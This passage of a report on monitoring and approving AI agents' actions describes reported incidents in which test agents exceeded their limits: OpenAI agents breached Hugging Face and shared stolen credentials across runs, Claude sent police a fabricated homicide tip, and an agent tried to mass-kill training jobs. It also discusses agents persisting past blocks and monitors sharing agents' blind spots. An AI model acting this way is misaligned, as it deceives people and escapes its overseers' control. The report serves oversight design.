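| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12.03 | A security tool reports unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17.37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |

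OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If the breach began with the disclosure on 11 July, the page would have arrived by 04.38 on 10 July. Staff following the 30-minute rule would have paused the test by 05.08, almost a day before the agents obtained anything from Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken five and a half hours, as they did on 19 July, they would have had over 18 hours to spare.

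Running the monitor and acting on its alert would therefore have been enough in this case, without an automatic pause. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying the incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence about future breaches than about this one. It also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would have raised on other tests that week.

The bigger doubt is whether staff would have acted on the page. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the 27 June alert among several signs that the company missed or didn't act on. Staff investigated that alert and traced the activity to the test. Because the test measured hacking ability, they may have seen activity that resembled hacking as normal. The 30-minute rule would help only if staff had to show that the agents were staying within the test's limits. If staff could call the alert a false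 alarm just because the agents were taking a hacking test, the test would have continued under the new rule too.

The alert on 19 July is a better argument for speed. At 14.43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to internal systems. Under the 30-minute rule, staff would have paused the activity by 12.33. The alert came just after 5 am on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, which may have slowed the response. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that serious signals there now page a responder within minutes, on any day.

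Pausing one run might not have been enough either. Agents in separate runs were leaving each other messages and sharing stolen credentials, so other runs could have continued after staff stopped the one that triggered the alert. OpenAI staff first stopped the test's active runs, then blocked new ones. By 23 July, they had shut down nearly all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, and on 25 July they stopped all training and use of the model itself. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt tests by type of work, agent or task, which would let staff stop a connected group of runs without stopping every test.

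The wider pauses delayed major training work. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold as of 18 August. Stopping one test on 27 June would have been far less disruptive, although OpenAI would probably still have needed to do much of the security work.

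### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account. The company had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a police tip form, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

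ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the authorities confirmed that Claude submitted the false tip. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police said the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, 83 days after the date on the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

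Checking the form before it was sent could have prevented this, but reviewing the whole run afterwards couldn't have, because sending a form takes a fraction of a second. A reviewer who knew that an AI agent was sending the tip would have needed little else to reject it, since a program can't have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia.

A prompt alert would still have been useful after the model sent the tip. The harm from a false tip comes mostly from what the police do with it, and they might not read it for hours. If a detective had read this one, a call from Anthropic the same day could have saved days of pointless work or kept an innocent person from becoming a suspect. After two months, a call could have done little more than correct the record. The spam filter that prevented the harm was outside Anthropic's control.

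Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This stops harmless tests as well as harmful ones, and prevents the company from studying how its models behave on live websites. But the people who run those websites never agreed to take part in the tests and can't pause them.

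## Which lessons from weapons, markets and networks hold for AI agents?

In weapons, markets and networks, the rules for automatic blocking depend on how long an action can wait, how much harm a wrong block does, how many actions there are to judge and who can reverse a mistake. Which of these fields AI agents resemble depends on the factor.

| Field | Can the action wait? | Reaction window | Cost of a wrong block | Volume | Who can undo the block |
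|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | No | Seconds to minutes | Deaths | A few shots in a war | Nobody after impact, though crews can abort some missiles in flight |
| Trading halts | Yes | Minutes, created by the halt | Late trades, missing prices | About 43 single-share pauses a day in the US | The exchange, by auction |
| Order limits | Yes | As long as the broker holds the order | A phone call, a late trade | Every order a broker sends | The trader, by correcting or splitting the order |
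| Intrusion prevention | Briefly | Under a second for a packet, minutes for most intruders | A page reload, or an outage | Millions of connections a day | The sender, by retrying, or an administrator |
| AI agents | Usually | Under a second for a running deletion, hours for a held one | A retry, or a lost night's work | Thousands of actions a day or more | The user or an administrator |

Order limits are probably the closest match for AI agents, because the order comes from the firm's own trader or program. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it goes further than the user wanted, it misjudges the damage, it follows instructions planted by an attacker, or it pursues a goal of its own. The first two are like Citigroup's mistyped basket. The third is closer to a network attack, where someone is looking for a way past the monitor.

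### Speed matters less and volume matters more

The Phalanx gun on a warship fires without human approval because a fast missile would hit the ship before anyone could approve the shot. An agent's command has no such deadline. Waiting 15 minutes for a reviewer usually delays the work by 15 minutes, and the agent may be able to do another part of the job while it waits.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that agents decide so quickly that overseers struggle to stop unauthorised actions in time. This is true when a monitor reviews actions as they run, but the agent's speed doesn't matter much if every risky command has to wait for a verdict.

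Speed matters when the agent's own work is urgent. Suppose an agent defends a company's network and tries to disconnect a computer that an intruder has just entered. The fastest intruders move to a second machine within 27 seconds, so holding the command for three minutes for human review could make it useless. The company would do better to approve such disconnections in advance, as the captain of an Aegis warship approves firing rules before a patrol.

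The volume of actions is a stronger reason to block without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would have 8,000 irreversible ones to approve. At three minutes each, that is 400 hours of work a day, enough to occupy 50 people for eight hours each.

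If a monitor flagged 0.4% of those 8,000 actions, a person would get 32 requests, about an hour and a half of work. The monitor would probably flag irreversible actions more often, but two people could still handle ten times as many requests. The 0.8% figure is also uncertain, because a language model made the judgements and some of the actions came from tests.

### Wrong blocks are cheap until they spread

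Commanders took away Patriot batteries' authority to fire in 2003 because a wrong shot kills. When a monitor wrongly blocks a coding agent, the agent usually only has to retry once, so a designer who copied the commanders' caution would let through a lot of harm to avoid minor delays.

A wrong block can do more harm when other work depends on the blocked action. If 40 agents are waiting for one agent to create a database table, a wrong block stops 41 agents. Blocks can also compound, as the trading halts of August 2015 did. Before setting a monitor to block, a company should find out which actions other agents or people are waiting for, and have somebody ready to release those actions quickly if the monitor blocks them.

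### What the agent does next

Unlike a blocked missile, a blocked agent might try again, and agents seem to be getting more persistent. OpenAI says its earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their environment, while its long-running model often kept trying.

Network intruders also look for another way in, but an administrator can't persuade them to stop. A monitor can explain its refusal to an agent and suggest an acceptable alternative. This is an advantage over the older fields, but it works only to the extent that the agent follows instructions.

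For the others, the monitor has to judge what an action would achieve, whatever form it takes. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge the program itself when an agent writes one to a file and then runs it, and to treat a chain of linked commands as a single action. A block can also limit what the agent can do afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, recommends in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that systems automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, an agent that has just tried to upload a private report to a public site could lose its internet access until the user replies.

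### Monitors that share the agent's mistakes

A language model that checks another language model may misread a vague request in the same way. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same model family as the agents it checked. If the agent treats "old branches" as including those on the shared server, a similar model could easily do the same.

Suppose a monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and a company adds a second monitor with the same miss rate. If their mistakes are independent, the two together miss about 3%. But if the second misses 60% of the harmful actions that the first misses, together they miss about 10%.

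This weakens ASD's recommendation that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents plus a person approve those with high stakes. Three copies of one model may catch little more than one copy would. A different model would help more, as would a fixed rule or a test run that shows what the command changes. People don't always provide an independent check either, since Anthropic's testers caught very few of the commands that the classifier missed.

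### How current guidance ranks actions

Most recent guidance sorts an agent's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Partnership on AI adds the agent's "affordances", such as memory that lasts between sessions or the freedom to combine tools, because these make failures more likely and harder to spot.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends letting low-risk, reversible actions run, notifying an operator when medium-risk actions run, and holding high-risk or irreversible actions for approval. It lists treating every action the same way as a common mistake.

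IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | Act once the user confirms, with an audit every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
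| 10% | Production deployments, security changes | Nothing |

The option in the last row, keeping the action away from the agent altogether, is not among the four responses. The first row shows that reversibility can be misleading. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the user who confirms the reset is the attacker, and resetting the password again doesn't undo what the attacker read in the meantime.

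In the cost model, stakes and reversibility mostly determine L, the loss from a harmful action. Dayos's question about realistic review roughly concerns m, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer approves. B, the loss from a wrong block, plays a much smaller part in these rankings. Sending company secrets to an outside site and changing a live database both have high stakes and are hard to reverse, so both would need approval under AWS's tiers. But blocking a harmless upload does very little harm, while blocking a harmless database change could delay a release.

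### Five actions

Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale where 0 is something like overwriting a scratch file (a temporary file in the agent's own workspace) and 10 is something like leaking a company's entire source code. Both are among the five actions below. A force-push replaces a branch's history, including other people's work if they share the branch. A database migration changes how a live database is organised. The last action is based on a case inside Anthropic, where an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

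All the values are assumptions, in dollars. The chance of harm, p, applies to an action that the monitor has already flagged.

| Flagged action | p | L, loss if harmful | B, cost of a wrong block | D, cost of waiting 15 minutes | g, share of loss done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch file | 2% | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Force-push to a shared branch | 10% | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Send secrets outside the company | 5% | 1,000,000 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
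| Migrate a production database | 5% | 100,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Stop 2,000 running jobs | 10% | 200,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 1 |

Wrongly blocking a force-push does little harm because the agent can save its work on a new branch and ask the user. The last action has a high B because the jobs may be leftovers that waste $2,000 an hour until someone stops them.

A habitual reviewer spends $2 of time on each request and, like Anthropic's testers, approves 86.4% of harmful actions. A careful reviewer spends $10 and approves 10% of them. Both wrongly reject 3% of harmless actions. The formulas give the expected costs below, with the careful reviewer in the last column.

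| Flagged action | Allow | Block | Hold, habitual reviewer | Hold, careful reviewer | Let run and ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch file | 0.02 | 0.98 | 7 | 15 | 10 |
| Force-push to a shared branch | 200 | 4.50 | 179 | 35 | 120 |
| Send secrets outside the company | 50,000 | 19 | 43,207 | 5,015 | 50,011 |
| Migrate a production database | 5,000 | 1,900 | 4,427 | 615 | 2,817 |
| Stop 2,000 running jobs | 20,000 | 3,600 | 17,840 | 2,568 | 20,118 |

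The monitor should allow the scratch deletion and block the force-push and the secrets, whoever is reviewing. It should hold the migration and the mass stop for review if the reviewer is careful, but block them if the reviewer approves out of habit.

If nobody is there to answer, holding an action is a slower way of blocking it, and letting it run while waiting is the same as allowing it. Only the first two columns then matter, and by those, blocking is better for every action except the scratch deletion.

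For the migration, asking a careful reviewer is worthwhile when the chance of harm is between about 0.1% and 16%. With a habitual reviewer, the range is only 0.8% to 2.1%. At the assumed 5% chance of harm, holding the migration for review is better than blocking it if the reviewer catches at least 64% of harmful migrations. Participants in Yan's experiment, who caught about 60% of out-of-bounds actions, would fall just short. For the mass stop, the reviewer has to catch at least 85%.

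The force-push result depends on the agent having an easy alternative. If the user is rushing to remove a leaked password from the branch's history, a wrong block might cost $500. Blocking would then cost $450, compared with $48 for holding the push for a careful reviewer. The result for secrets is much more robust, since blocking beats allowing if more than about one in 50,000 flagged uploads is harmful.

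Letting the action run while asking a human isn't the cheapest response for any of the five, which casts some doubt on AWS's middle tier. It would suit slower work, such as an agent reassigning 500 support tickets one at a time over six hours. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assignments are wrong, the whole batch would lose $1,000 if they were, and a wrong block costs $50. If a careful reviewer answers after 15 minutes, when the agent has moved 4% of the tickets, letting it run while asking has an expected cost of about $18. Holding the action until the reviewer answers would cost $21 if the delay costs $5, blocking it would cost $48, and allowing it without asking would cost $50.

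### Should a person approve every consequential action?

The security agencies want human approval before any high-impact action. The guidance ASD published with partner agencies in other countries lists examples such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. ASD (2026) repeated in August that a person should review, approve and monitor what agents do. IMDA asks for approval before irreversible actions, such as payments, and unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

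The main argument for such a rule is that nobody knows p very well for a new kind of agent. If a company has underestimated how often its agent damages databases, an approval step limits how many it can damage before anyone notices. A named approver can also explain the decision later. Amazon seems to have found this reasoning persuasive. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* connects lost orders at the company with advice an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. After the losses, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI.

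Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to stop paying close attention. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that he compares them to an emergency-room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, misses a real emergency. An opinion piece in Military Times, *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), makes a similar complaint about defence organisations that rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes.

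Human approval gives false assurance mainly when it replaces other protection. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a company relying on human approval instead of the classifier would miss about eight times as many dangerous commands. Using both would add almost no protection over the classifier alone and would slow the work somewhat.

Anthropic argues that it is too early to require any particular form of oversight, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Its evidence is that experienced users of Claude Code let everything run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This shows that they pay some attention, but it is weak evidence that they would stop a harmful action, because users most often interrupted to supply technical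 details or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when people use it with fewer interruptions.

ASD's joint guidance calls for human approval of high-impact actions, while Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every action. Both positions allow a short list of actions that need a person's approval. In Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, for example, a user always lets the agent read a calendar but has to approve each invitation it sends.

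But a short list doesn't guarantee careful review. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before many prompts could have tired them. The request must also make the danger clear. AWS warns that review becomes a formality if the reviewer sees only the proposed action, without the data behind it or its likely consequences. IMDA recommends keeping requests short and stating the risk in them, requiring a written justification for the riskiest decisions, and auditing whether the approvals work.

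A legal requirement for human approval would therefore do more good if it also required companies to measure how many harmful requests their reviewers catch, for example by planting test cases. It should also let companies ban some actions outright. With the values above, holding an upload of secrets for a careful reviewer gives a loss of 5,015, compared with 19 for blocking it, so replacing the ban with human approval would make the company less safe.

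### When nobody answers

AWS treats approval requests without a time limit as a mistake, because the agent may wait indefinitely. It recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. If each reviewer answers 80% of requests in time, independently of the other, adding the second cuts unanswered requests from 20% to 4%. Reviewers who sleep at the same time will miss many of the same requests, so the second reviewer should work different hours.

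After that, the default should depend on how much harm allowing or blocking the action would do. For the last four of the five actions, the default should be to refuse. For the urgent website repair in the earlier example, allowing was much less harmful than blocking, so the monitor should allow it if no one answers. Such cases will be rare, and a company with many of them on its list probably needs someone on call. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the same kind of default, applied to whole runs.

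Refusing can also leave a task half done, so it is better to ask before the first step.

### When the monitor breaks

Unlike a flag, a monitor breakdown gives no evidence about whether an action is harmful, so the chance of harm returns to the base rate for that type of action. Suppose that rate is one in 200 for each of the four consequential types when nobody has flagged the action. The expected loss for an unchecked migration is then 500 if it is allowed, 1,990 if it is blocked and about 170 if it is held for a careful reviewer. For the mass stop, the expected losses are 1,000, 3,980 and about 730. Both should go to a person during a breakdown. Blocking still has the lowest expected loss for force-pushes and uploads of secrets, and the agent can go on deleting scratch files.

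Always failing open or always failing closed is therefore too crude for an agent with varied tasks. ASD recommends "graceful degradation", where an agent keeps some of its functions when others fail. Claude Code's simpler rule of failing closed makes sense for short breakdowns, since the agent can try again a few minutes later. If an agent or an attacker could have caused the breakdown, p is much higher than the base rate, and refusing every consequential action is safer.

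### When blocks accumulate

When a monitor repeatedly blocks an agent, either the agent keeps trying to do something harmful or the monitor keeps making the same mistake. A person should look in both cases. The limits in Claude Code and Codex count every block equally, but three blocked visits to an unfamiliar website probably matter less than one blocked attempt to copy a password file.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, used in the company's own tests, that looks for models trying aggressively to probe or escape the test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. A single detection is enough for it to block the action before it runs, end the task and then alert a person. Ending the task automatically is reasonable here because the company can usually rerun a test that was stopped by mistake. If an agent were halfway through a customer's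 migration, cutting its permissions and asking the user would do less harm than ending the task.

### Who may change the rules

ASD leaves it to the system's designers or operators to decide when an action needs approval, and says agents must not change their own privileges. Anthropic's classifier has a rule against an agent editing its own permission settings. An agent shouldn't be able to ask less often than the rules require, but it can still ask more often. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

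The company also has to enforce the rules outside the agent. IMDA prefers system controls to written instructions, which an agent can bypass or "forget" during a long task. It says users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A junior engineer who can't change the production database shouldn't be able to approve an agent's request to do so. Users can reasonably make the rules stricter for their own work, but only an administrator should be able to loosen a hard limit.

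Exceptions tend to outlast the reason for them, as Citigroup's relaxed price check did. Coding agents have the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" on a busy afternoon is unlikely to remember it three months later, so an exception should expire after a day or at the end of the task unless somebody renews it.

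Network administrators first run new blocking rules in alert-only mode, and a company can do the same with new rules for an agent's monitor unless the danger is immediate. Somebody on duty should also be able to switch off a faulty rule within minutes, using a login that the monitor can't block. The company should record who switched it off and why.
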